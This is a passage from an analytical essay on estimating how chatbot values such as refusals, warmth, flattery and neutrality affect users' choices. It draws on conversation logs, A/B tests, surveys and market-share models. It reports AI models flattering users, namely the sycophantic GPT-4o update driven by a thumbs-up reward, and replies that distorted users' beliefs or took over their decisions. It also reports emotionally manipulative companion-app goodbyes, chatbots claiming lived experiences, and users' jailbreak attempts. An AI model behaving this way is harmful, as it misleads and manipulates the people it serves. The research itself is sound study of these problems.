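In one of the refused cartoon conversations, the predicted chance of continuing was 29% and the user left, so the surprise was −0.29. The second sum corrects for predictions that are systematically too high or too low, and gives the most weight to answered prompts that are usually refused. Across all 36,410 conversations with that version of GPT-4 Turbo, a refusal lowered the chance that the user continued by an estimated 13.4 percentage points.

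Thirteen cases had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. Each case is one model in one collection of conversations. Some models appear twice because two of the collections came from WildChat, one a sample of general traffic and the other a sample chosen for risky prompts.

| Model | Effect on continuing (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
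| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, risky sample | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, risky sample | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, general traffic | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
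| GPT-4.1 mini, risky sample | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, before any chat training | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, risky sample | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Seven cases show a loss of about 3 to 17 points, and six show no clear effect. Of those six, the GPT-4.1 mini estimate rules out a loss of even one point, while the GPT-3.5 Turbo estimate rules out very little. Adjusting for prompts changes some estimates a great deal. For Koala-13b, it shrinks the gap between refused and answered conversations from 21 points to 3.

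The method assumes that, once prompts have the same content and risk score, nothing else affects both the refusal and the user's decision to continue. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, could violate this assumption. If the model reacts to a marker in the prompt that the embedding misses, and people who write jailbreaks are unusually persistent, the comparison mixes their persistence with the effect of refusing. In four of the seven cases with a clear loss, such a hidden factor would have to at least triple the odds of refusal to overturn the finding in one of the matched comparisons.

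The assumption is most believable for exact duplicates, but the main estimate goes well beyond them. With only closely matched prompts, the loss was 31 points instead of 17 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and 4 instead of 10 for the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Both estimates show a loss, but the figures are only a rough guide to its size.

### What a further message is worth

Kireyev notes that the method measures drop-off within a conversation, not whether people stop using the chatbot. In the three largest WildChat cases, roughly four in five matched pairs came from a single internet address, often because someone had submitted the same prompt again. A person who abandons a conversation after a refusal and pastes the same request into a new one counts as having dropped out of the first, despite still using the chatbot.

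Users who stay are not necessarily content. After a refusal, 58% of non-empty follow-up messages repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% used jailbreak tactics to try to get around the refusal. After an answer, only 6.5% of follow-up messages used such tactics. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model try again, and it often produced the content it had just refused. The positive estimate for that model therefore reflects users' persistence rather than a liking for refusals.

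According to Kireyev's summary, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined how popular companion apps respond when users say goodbye, then ran experiments in which emotionally manipulative replies made people stay longer. A developer who looked only at continued use would count those replies as an improvement.

The refusal estimates also come from old models and unusual users. The newest model is GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025, and the conversations end in July 2025. Both collections came from free research sites that attract enthusiasts and testers. GPT-4o's loss from refusing was more than twice as large in general traffic as in the risky sample, so the effect varies even for a single model. The method treats all refusals alike, so it can't separate dislike of an ethical policy from disappointment at getting no answer, a problem Arena votes share.

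The approach should work for other value attributes, though. Kireyev suggests hedging, length and formatting, and one could also label whether an answer corrected the user's false claim or took a side in a political dispute. But the model must show the attribute in some answers and not in others when given the same prompt, which is a serious restriction. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, often so predictably that too few comparable answers remained for a precise estimate. If a developer trains a value into a model firmly, there will be almost no chance variation to study. The method can therefore estimate how refusals affect users for requests the model sometimes refuses, but not for requests it always refuses, which may matter most to the developer.

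### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had far better data than these logs when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, but the data still supported the wrong decision. The update, which OpenAI released to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April, made the model markedly more sycophantic. By the evening of 27 April, OpenAI was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the effect. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

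OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than a candid one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on the thumbs signal. Training then favours flattery if the thumbs signal has more than 0.4 times the weight of the main one.

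Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model looked good, and an A/B test suggested that the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' favourable reaction and released the update despite the testers' unease.

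An A/B test assigns versions at random, so the users' approval was probably a real response to the update. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, so users may have liked the flattery, or liked the other changes enough to tolerate it. OpenAI has not published the size of the effect on ratings or use. The episode is good evidence that users can give favourable ratings to a model after a change in its values that the developer considers a mistake, but it does not show how much users want to be flattered.

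User feedback also played some part in the reversal. OpenAI watched early use and internal signals, including feedback, for two days after the release before it concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. The same kind of evidence that had supported the release may have looked different once far more people had the update, or once they had used it for longer. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), favours the second possibility. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

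In its fuller account of 2 May 2025, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks. It promised to let behavioural problems, including those involving personality and deception, block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase in which users could give direct feedback. These measures all add evidence from outside the ratings, which makes sense if the ratings reward the behaviour OpenAI wants to catch.

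### Approval in the moment and regret afterwards

Claude's users also give high ratings to some conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. A model that declares a user's partner "toxic", for instance, has different values from one that helps the user work out what they want from the relationship.

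The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 4.5 grade each conversation from "none" to "severe" on each kind of risk. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, Anthropic puts severe cases at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. More than 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's, a loose standard on a four-level scale.

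To study approval, Sharma and colleagues graded more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held across subjects, so it isn't merely a result of people giving higher ratings when they discuss relationships than when they discuss code.

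The ratings looked different when the conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened:

| Sign in the conversation | Thumbs-up share compared with the average |
|---|---|
| The user adopted a false belief | Higher |
| The user made a moral judgment that wasn't his own | Lower |
| The user took an action out of keeping with his values | Lower |

Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to say they regretted it. Their thumbs-down ratings are unsurprising, because the researchers often identified these cases by the users' regret. The ratings from users who had adopted false beliefs are more informative. Many of them still held those beliefs, so they had no reason to rate the conversation poorly. A thumbs rating can capture a harm only if the user notices it, connects it with the chatbot and returns to the same conversation to rate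 it.

None of this establishes that users prefer the riskier behaviour. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who seek a verdict on a quarrel may be more inclined to thank whoever gives one. Anthropic also warns that people who leave ratings may not be typical, and that they tend to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad.

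Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model, which scores answers during training, would reward such behaviour. The model they used had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into the behaviour, drew up to 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the one the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more answers did not change the rate of risky ones much, so the preference model did not favour them as strongly as the raw thumbs ratings did, but it did not do much to reduce them either.

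### Liking and wanting over four weeks

The best evidence on how preferences change with use comes from an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot for a month, reported by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, since someone can keep smoking long after they stop enjoying it. The researchers asked whether liking and wanting can also separate when people use chatbots that act like friends.

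The researchers made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, from cold and formal to very warm. They did this by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations at different strengths. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotion and took an interest in the user. They also claimed to have lived experiences, so the versions differed in honesty about what the chatbot is as well as in tone. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

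After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Participants never rated the warm versions as more helpful than the cold ones.

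Signs of wanting moved the other way. Participants' weekly ratings of how sad they felt when conversations ended averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions, and rose faster over the month. At the end, people who had used a warm version were also almost 6 points more inclined to seek companionship from an AI in future. Yet a month with a warm chatbot made no detectable difference to their emotional health or to their loneliness and social connections.

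These are averages, and Kirk and colleagues found that only 23% of participants showed the worrying pattern of coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Warmth accounted for only a small part of that figure. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. The most intense version was also less appealing than the moderately warm one, so a single weight for warmth would be wrong for the same reason as a single weight for flattery.

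The measure of wanting also has a weakness. The researchers scheduled the sessions, so they didn't observe whether people would have come back unprompted. Sadness at parting and the intention to seek companionship were self-reported. At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, but the warm versions as a group received no more goodbyes than the cold ones.

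The evidence for the change in liking is stronger. If the gap shrank at a steady rate, it would still have been between 9 and 10 points after a working week of daily conversations. A one-week A/B test would therefore have measured most of the initial appeal of warmth and little of its decline.

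## What market share reveals

People settle on a chatbot for everyday use based on months of experience, but also on price, the company's reputation and which assistant came with their phone. Market shares reflect millions of these choices. Economists have a standard method for estimating each product's appeal from market shares, but the estimate is a single total for everything that attracts people to the product.

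### From shares to average appeal

The method extends the random utility model from two answers to a whole market. People can also choose none of the products, and analysts fix the average score of that option at zero. With the same assumption about chance as before, the shares are:

```
share of product j  = e^S(j) / (1 + e^S(1) + e^S(2) + ...)
share choosing none = 1      / (1 + e^S(1) + e^S(2) + ...)
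```

Dividing the first line by the second removes the denominator, and taking the logarithm gives the average score, or appeal:

```
ln(share of j / share choosing none) = S(j)
```

If 60% of adults mainly use chatbot A, 15% mainly use chatbot B and 25% use neither, A's appeal is ln(60/25) = 0.88 and B's is ln(15/25) = −0.51, so A leads by 1.39 units. The lead equals ln(60/15), so it would be the same if the analyst counted more non-users and the shares became 40%, 10% and 50%.

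The number of non-users does matter for predicting how many new people a change would attract, and analysts often guess it. *Demand estimation without knowledge of outside good shares* (Bugni, Horowitz and Zhang, 2026) cites a survey of 29 papers in leading economics journals that used a more flexible version of this model. Of those papers, 24 relied on an ad hoc assumption about the size of the market.

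The analyst then has to divide the 1.39 units among everything that could have produced them. Here are three of the many possible divisions:

| Capability | Price | Default placement | Brand and habit | Values | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.49 | −0.50 | 1.39 |

In the first row, users don't care about the difference in values; in the second, they prefer A's values; and in the third, they dislike A's values but use A anyway. Data from many months can narrow down the first three columns, because benchmark scores and prices change and companies gain or lose deals to put their assistants on phones. The last two columns are much harder to separate.

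### Why a constant value looks like a brand

Suppose that A's maker has always trained its models to be one unit more candid than B's. In month t, the lead is:

```
S(A,t) − S(B,t) = w1 × capability gap(t) − w2 × price gap(t)
                  + brand gap + w3 × 1
```

The last two terms are the same every month, so the data reveal only their sum. If the sum is 0.8, the brand could be worth 0.5 and candour 0.3, or the brand could be worth 1.3 and candour −0.5.

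Economists usually give each company its own constant in the regression, called a fixed effect, which absorbs everything about the company that doesn't change. This keeps a strong brand from distorting the estimates for capability and price, but it also absorbs any of the company's values that stay the same. One could check whether more candid companies have higher fixed effects, but with only about eight large chatbot companies, any other trait the candid ones happened to share would explain the pattern just as well.

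### Shares of what?

A company's share also depends on whether it is measured in people, visits, tokens or revenue. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou, who works for a company called Profound, weighted the answers to match the age and education of American AI users. All the figures in the table are shares of people.

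| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Main assistant for coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% | 39% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% | 15% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% | 33% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% | – |
| Grok | 19.9% | 1.8% | – |

Measured by main assistant, ChatGPT's lead over Claude is ln(58.2/7.0), or 2.12 units. Among people who use AI for coding, it is 0.17. A brand or a set of values that appealed equally to everyone for every task would produce the same lead in both columns. Most of the lead must therefore depend on the task or on who does it. Coders, for example, are younger than other users and may have different tastes.

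According to Zou, 34% of Claude's users are on a paid plan, compared with 32% of ChatGPT's and 18% of Gemini's. Four in five of ChatGPT's paying users pay for it themselves, but only 28% of Copilot's do, and an employer or school pays for the rest. A chatbot's share of revenue therefore partly reflects the preferences of employers and schools.

The logit model also assumes that each person picks one product, but about 43% of Zou's respondents use different assistants for different tasks. Among those whose main assistant is Claude, the share is 51%. An analyst can deal with this by treating each task as a separate choice. This also preserves more information, because someone who uses Claude for code and ChatGPT for advice has revealed two preferences, and recording only their main assistant would omit one.

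Surveys of switching add only limited evidence about users' values. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 chatbot users, reports that 11 of the 14 people who had switched to Claude came from ChatGPT, as did 18 of the 21 who had switched to Gemini. But ChatGPT had the most users to lose, so we would expect most switchers to come from it whatever their reasons.

### What demand studies have measured

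The most detailed work on demand for language models concerns businesses. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers buy access to hundreds of models, and from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Buyers pay by the token, and about half of OpenRouter's recent tokens were for programming. The ranking is very different from Zou's. Google and Anthropic together accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's tokens until September 2025, when xAI's cheap coding model took a large share from both.

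Demirer and colleagues estimated how demand responds to price, expressed as an elasticity, the percentage change in tokens when the price rises by 1%. The estimate depended on what the regression held fixed:

| What the regression holds fixed | Price elasticity |
|---|---|
| The date | −0.55 |
| The date and the model | −1.08 |
| Each model on each date, and each model at each hosting company | −1.11 |

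The first estimate is too small because better models cost more, so high prices appear to put off fewer buyers than they do. The other two avoid this by comparing different prices for the same model. All three estimates cover only open-source models, which anyone can download, so several companies can host the same model and charge different prices. On a given day, a host whose price for a model was 1% higher than usual relative to its competitors' prices sold about 1.1% fewer tokens.

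The regression also included speed, waiting time and the length of text a model can handle, but no value attribute. Adding one would not have been simple, because the price estimates are credible only when the buyer gets the same model from every host, and the model's values then don't vary. OpenRouter does list each host's data retention policy, which is arguably a value attribute of the host, but the regression leaves it out.

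Even the price estimates are fragile. OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many requests, partly on price, so some of the measured response to price comes from an algorithm and not from buyers. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) re-estimated the elasticities with more detailed OpenRouter data and found that they became small and statistically insignificant once it controlled for each model on each date and for the host. Researchers disagree about the effect of price even though price can be observed exactly, so an estimate of the effect of candour from the same kind of data would need strong support.

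Model quality matters much more for some tasks than others. Demirer and colleagues measured quality with a composite of benchmark results. Programmers bought models with an average score of 0.51, while people who wanted translations bought models with an average of 0.32. Role-play users also chose much less capable models. They may have wanted cheaper models, or they may have avoided the leading ones because those refuse to write sexual or violent scenes. Arena voters also dislike refusals. The study has no data on refusals, so we can't tell from it which reason applies.

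Open-source models cost roughly 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark score, yet their share of OpenRouter's tokens peaked at 45% in August 2025 and fell to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss some differences in capability, or that buyers may worry about reputation, privacy or customer support. Buyers' values could also matter, but the shares would not show how much.

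### What switching shows that shares do not

New releases show which products people see as close substitutes. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one-for-one as use of the new model grew. Use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely fell. MIT FutureTech's workshop summary *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* concludes from this research that demand for new models rarely comes from other companies' users.

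The simple logit model instead predicts that a new product takes customers from every existing product in proportion to their shares, so Claude 3.7 should have taken users from GPT-4o as well. The more flexible version that Bugni and colleagues study lets people differ in their weights. Some buyers could then consistently like whatever Claude models have in common, and would move from one Claude model to the next.

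That common element might be skill at programming, a familiar tone, instructions developers have already written for Claude, or Anthropic's choices about values. The pattern isn't universal, since Gemini 2.0 Flash attracted new use without visibly taking it from any rival. Demirer and colleagues compared usage only before and after each release, so anything else that happened in the same weeks could have affected the results.

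Few businesses spread their work evenly across models. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still gave over 90% of their work to one model. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, described the use of several models as common among apps. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* later found that only 35.8% of OpenRouter applications used two or more models in April 2026, the last month of its data. Demirer and colleagues, whose paper replaces *Demand for LLMs*, think most firms are only trying out the alternatives. A firm that tests a second model and returns to the first has made an informed choice, but one that never tests a second may be happy with the first or may not have thought about it, in which case its values would have no influence on the choice.

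### Refusal policies and market share

*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) is one demand study that does include a value attribute, refusals. It uses LMArena votes to estimate how refusals affect the market shares of proprietary and open-source models.

In their model, a user decides whether to write a safe or a risky prompt and chooses the chatbot that gives the best response, allowing for a possible refusal. Modeling these choices together matters because a stricter policy can lead some users to take their risky prompts to another chatbot and others to stop writing them. An analyst who assumed a fixed number of risky prompts would miss the second effect.

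Kireyev and Vitorino find that proprietary models give better responses and have larger market shares, but also refuse more often. Because response quality also affects market share, comparing only shares and refusal rates could wrongly suggest that users like refusals. Quality hid the effect of price in the same way in the first price estimate above.

An invented example shows how their simulations work. Model P has 1.39 more units of appeal than model O, so it gets 80% of safe prompts. Refusing a prompt lowers a model's appeal for that prompt by 3 units. P refuses 80% of risky prompts, which lowers its average appeal for those prompts by 2.4 units, and O refuses 10%, which lowers its average by 0.3. P's lead of 1.39 becomes a deficit of 0.71, so it gets 33% of risky prompts. If a fifth of all prompts are risky, P's overall share is 71%.

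Now suppose a regulator requires both models to follow the same policy. Refusals no longer affect which model people choose, so P gets 80% of every kind of prompt. The number of risky prompts also changes, because people write fewer when they expect a refusal. The table measures concentration by adding the squares of the two shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly and 0.5 for an even split.

| Policy | Risky prompts, per 100 prompts | P's overall share | Concentration | Risky prompts answered, per 100 prompts |
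|---|---|---|---|---|
| P strict, O lenient | 20 | 71% | 0.58 | 13 |
| Both strict | 9 | 80% | 0.68 | 2 |
| Both lenient | 46 | 80% | 0.68 | 41 |

Kireyev and Vitorino reach the same conclusions about concentration using estimates from real votes. Strict moderation by proprietary companies makes the market less concentrated, because weaker open-source models can compete for risky prompts. A uniform policy for all models could make it more concentrated in favour of the proprietary ones. They also trace an "efficient frontier", the set of policies under which reducing concentration any further means giving up some safety. In the example, making both models lenient is off the frontier, because under the mixed policy the market is less concentrated and the models answer fewer risky prompts.

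The design has an advantage over total market shares. A refusal policy affects risky prompts and leaves safe ones alone, while a company's brand, price and default placement apply to both. Subtracting P's lead on safe prompts from its lead on risky prompts removes them:

```
lead on risky prompts − lead on safe prompts = −0.71 − 1.39 = −2.10

= −3 × (0.80 − 0.10)
```

The result matches the 3 units that users lose from a refusal. This estimate would be wrong if P's quality advantage were also smaller on risky prompts, for instance because training had made its violent fiction dull. As with the votes, the 3 units include users' annoyance at getting no answer as well as any objection to the policy.

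The conclusion about uniform rules also depends on whether the rules would work. Demirer and colleagues note that people can modify open-source models after downloading them. If users could remove the refusals from O, a rule for both models would in practice restrict only P, and the market would look like the first row of the table.

### Can free, blind votes stand in for purchases?

Kireyev and Vitorino's market shares are based on free, blind votes. This is partly a strength for studying values, because price, brand and default placement can't affect the votes, and the analyst doesn't have to divide up a total like the 1.39 units above.

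Arena voters don't choose a model in advance, and they find out whether it refuses only when they read its answer. Customers who want a lenient chatbot first have to learn which one is lenient. If few people know, a refusal policy will change market shares less than the votes predict.

Reputation shapes purchases in other ways too. Zou found that 76% of Claude's users put it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 41% of people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it. She concludes that users come to trust Claude through experience, but people who already trusted it may also have been more likely to start using it. A survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations. Either way, most potential customers view Claude differently from its users, and blind votes don't record either group's opinion of it.

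A small lead in votes can also correspond to a much larger lead in market share, because customers judge a chatbot by many answers. Suppose A's answer beats B's in 55% of votes, about the margin between Arena's first and fifteenth models. A customer who compared 100 pairs of answers, each with a 55% chance of going A's way, would have about an 82% chance of preferring A's answers more often and only a 13% chance of preferring B's more often. If all customers chose this way, A would have six times as many users as B, even without help from its brand. Real customers compare far fewer answers and remember them badly. The right conversion therefore lies somewhere between 55 to 45 and 82 to 13, but we can't tell where from votes alone.

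Votes therefore show the direction of a preference better than they predict sales. To convert votes into market share, one could regress gaps in market share on gaps in vote scores, with a constant for each company. The coefficient would show how much market share a given advantage in votes adds, provided that vote scores changed over time for reasons unrelated to advertising and price.

### Changes that would identify values

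Market data could show how much a chatbot's values affect users' choices if a company changed those values and nothing else. The clearest case is a change in refusal policy that doesn't change the model, such as a new setting on a separate moderation filter. Brand, capability and price would then stay the same, so they wouldn't affect a comparison between the weeks before and after.

In the first example, A had 60% of the market and B had 15%. Suppose A cuts its refusal rate on risky prompts from 80% to 30%, and a few months later the shares are 62% and 14%. A's lead has grown from 1.39 to 1.49. Dividing the 0.10 increase by the −0.5 change in the refusal rate gives a weight of −0.2. This weight is the effect on A's overall appeal of refusing all risky prompts rather than none. Most users never write such prompts, so the weight should be small even if the people who do write them care a great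 deal.

Outsiders can detect these changes even when companies don't announce them. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly tests models on more than 400 social issues and records what they refuse. The researchers ran it on GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek and OpenAI's separate moderation tool, and found signs of unannounced policy changes. An analyst could use such records to date each change and look for a shift in market share afterward.

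The effect of an unannounced change is also easier to measure, because the change affects users only through the answers they get. News of an announced change may alter the company's reputation among people who are never refused an answer. The timing can still mislead. If a company relaxes its policy because it is losing users, the continuing loss could make the new policy look unpopular. A change forced by a court or a new law avoids this problem.

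A staggered rollout offers a better comparison. Suppose a company introduces a policy in some countries in March and in others in June. Between March and June, its lead grows by 0.10 in the first group and by 0.04 in the second. If its lead would otherwise have grown equally in both groups, the policy accounts for the 0.06 difference, and the remaining 0.04 reflects events that affected both, such as a rival's bad release. That assumption is doubtful if the company started with the countries where it expected the policy to be most popular.

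Researchers could run a similar test on an open-source model offered by several hosting companies. If some hosts added a moderation filter and others didn't, they could rerun Demirer and colleagues' regression with a term for the filter. The model's capability and brand would be the same at every host. If a host added or removed its filter during the study, researchers could also separate the filter's effect from that of the host's reputation.

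Finally, a public dispute can change a company's reputation for its values without changing its product. For example, a company might turn down a military contract on ethical grounds. New sign-ups would then show how much customers value that stance, although some could come from publicity alone, since a fifth of the AI users in Zou's survey had never heard of Claude.

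## Why stated preferences and choices differ

A survey can ask about one value at a time, whereas market share also reflects brand, price and other factors. People tend to say that they want chatbots to be accurate, safe and fair, but these stated priorities poorly predict which answers the same people prefer when they rate them. Either the statements misreport what people want or the choices fail to reflect it, and a survey and a set of votes are not enough to determine which.

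### What people ask for

PRISM, one of the datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed, contains stated preferences and ratings from the same people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries in late 2023. Before participants talked to any chatbot, the researchers asked them to imagine instructing an AI how to behave and to describe, in two to five sentences, the traits it should always show and anything they didn't want to see.

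*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted these descriptions by the values they mentioned. The table shows how many of the 1,500 people took each view.

| Value | For | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping people from danger | 319 | 10 | 0 |
| Presenting varied viewpoints | 155 | 0 | 1 |
| Behaving like a human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
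| Guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing or biasing users | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Nearly half the participants asked for truthfulness, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. But they meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted plain facts, some wanted expert consensus with sources, some wanted to hear every side, and a few wanted unpopular truths that they thought political correctness was hiding. A chatbot that always cited expert consensus would please some of these people and seem censored to others.

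People may care about a value they didn't mention, since the typical description was only 40 words long and people may not ask for something they take for granted. The counts are also approximate, because two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Asking everyone about the same list of values avoids omissions. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024 and asked them to rate how important several criteria were "when choosing AI-enabled services", from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

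| Criterion | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias and ensure fairness | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected strong supporters of free speech to be more critical of efforts to reduce bias, but these supporters rated such efforts slightly more important than others did. The researchers suggest that people may not think of a chatbot's output as speech. The wording may also have raised the ratings, because each criterion describes a benefit without mentioning possible drawbacks. Someone can rate measures against harmful content as very important and still object when a chatbot refuses to help with a crime novel.

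### Comparing statements with ratings

PRISM's participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to show how strongly they agreed with statements about model attributes, such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". They then held about six conversations each. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer. After each conversation, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered in choosing their favourite.

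| Attribute | Importance in general | Importance in the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 82.6 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 79.4 |
| Well written | 86.8 | 82.6 |
| Safe | 80.5 | 72.1 |
| Summarises several viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| Creative | 69.8 | 62.1 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | 67.0 |

Participants rated six of the seven attributes as less important to their choice than in general, but they rated reflecting their own values as more important. Some of that increase may come from letting participants mark an attribute as not applicable, which removed many conversations where values were irrelevant. Across participants, Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between what people called important in general and the reasons they gave for their choices.

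Those reasons are self-reports too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested whether stated importance predicted the ratings themselves, using 29,347 answers that 1,396 of the participants had rated. In simplified form, their regression is:

```
rating = average level in that conversation
         + (b + c × stated importance) × amount of the attribute in the answer
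         + terms for other features, the model and the position on screen
```

The coefficient c shows whether people who call an attribute important also reward it more. The first term removes differences between prompts and between generous and harsh raters. Because some people rate everything as important, the researchers measured each attribute's importance relative to the same person's other answers.

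The result depended heavily on how they measured the attribute. When they measured it from the answer's text, for example by counting cautionary phrases as a sign of safety, c averaged 0.09 rating points (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25). Length, which the survey never asked about, had a far larger effect, with answers one standard deviation longer scoring 5.56 points higher. But the number of cautionary phrases was barely related to how safe participants thought an answer was, so the near-zero result may only reflect a poor measure.

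Chen and colleagues therefore also measured each model by how other participants had rated it on the attribute. With this measure, c averaged 0.93, and it fell to −0.06 when they deliberately matched each priority with the wrong attribute. People who cared about creativity, for instance, tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative. This is evidence that stated priorities have some connection with choices. The measure is still imprecise, because it describes a model's general reputation rather than the answer the participant saw, and models that did well on one attribute usually did well on all of them.

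Knowing a person's stated priorities did not detectably help predict their choices. A regression without this information put two answers in the right order 65.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of adding the priorities, which changed accuracy by between −0.23 and +0.02 percentage points. Separately, *Drift* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo predicted PRISM participants' preferences with about 57% accuracy from their self-descriptions and stated preferences.

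Concrete requests were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Questions about values might work better if they were equally concrete. Asking "Should a chatbot tell you which party's tax plan is better?" leaves less room for interpretation than asking how important neutrality is.

### Political neutrality

A stated wish for neutrality is hard to compare with a choice because people who ask for it can want a chatbot to change in opposite directions. Of the 265 people who objected to a chatbot influencing its users, some wanted to make up their own minds, while others distrusted the companies or governments behind it. They also disagreed about which way existing chatbots lean. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale quote complaints about a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and about a "woke/liberal" one.

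The PRISM ratings partly match the stated wish. Movva and colleagues found that participants favoured a neutral tone and disliked both firm opinions and refusals to comment. Kirk and colleagues found that phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered ratings, though by less than refusals did. In Chen and colleagues' regression, refusals and disclaimers of this kind lowered an answer's rating by 2.14 points, but the drop was 1.18 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics. People seem to tolerate some reticence when they expect disagreement.

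The ratings showed less sign of a preference for balance. Participants had rated summarising several viewpoints at 76 out of 100, but when they compared two answers from the same model, phrases that introduce other viewpoints made almost no difference to their ratings. Counting phrases may again be too crude a measure of balance. Participants thought that longer answers covered more viewpoints, and length had a larger effect in controversial conversations, so part of the apparent preference for length could be a preference for balance.

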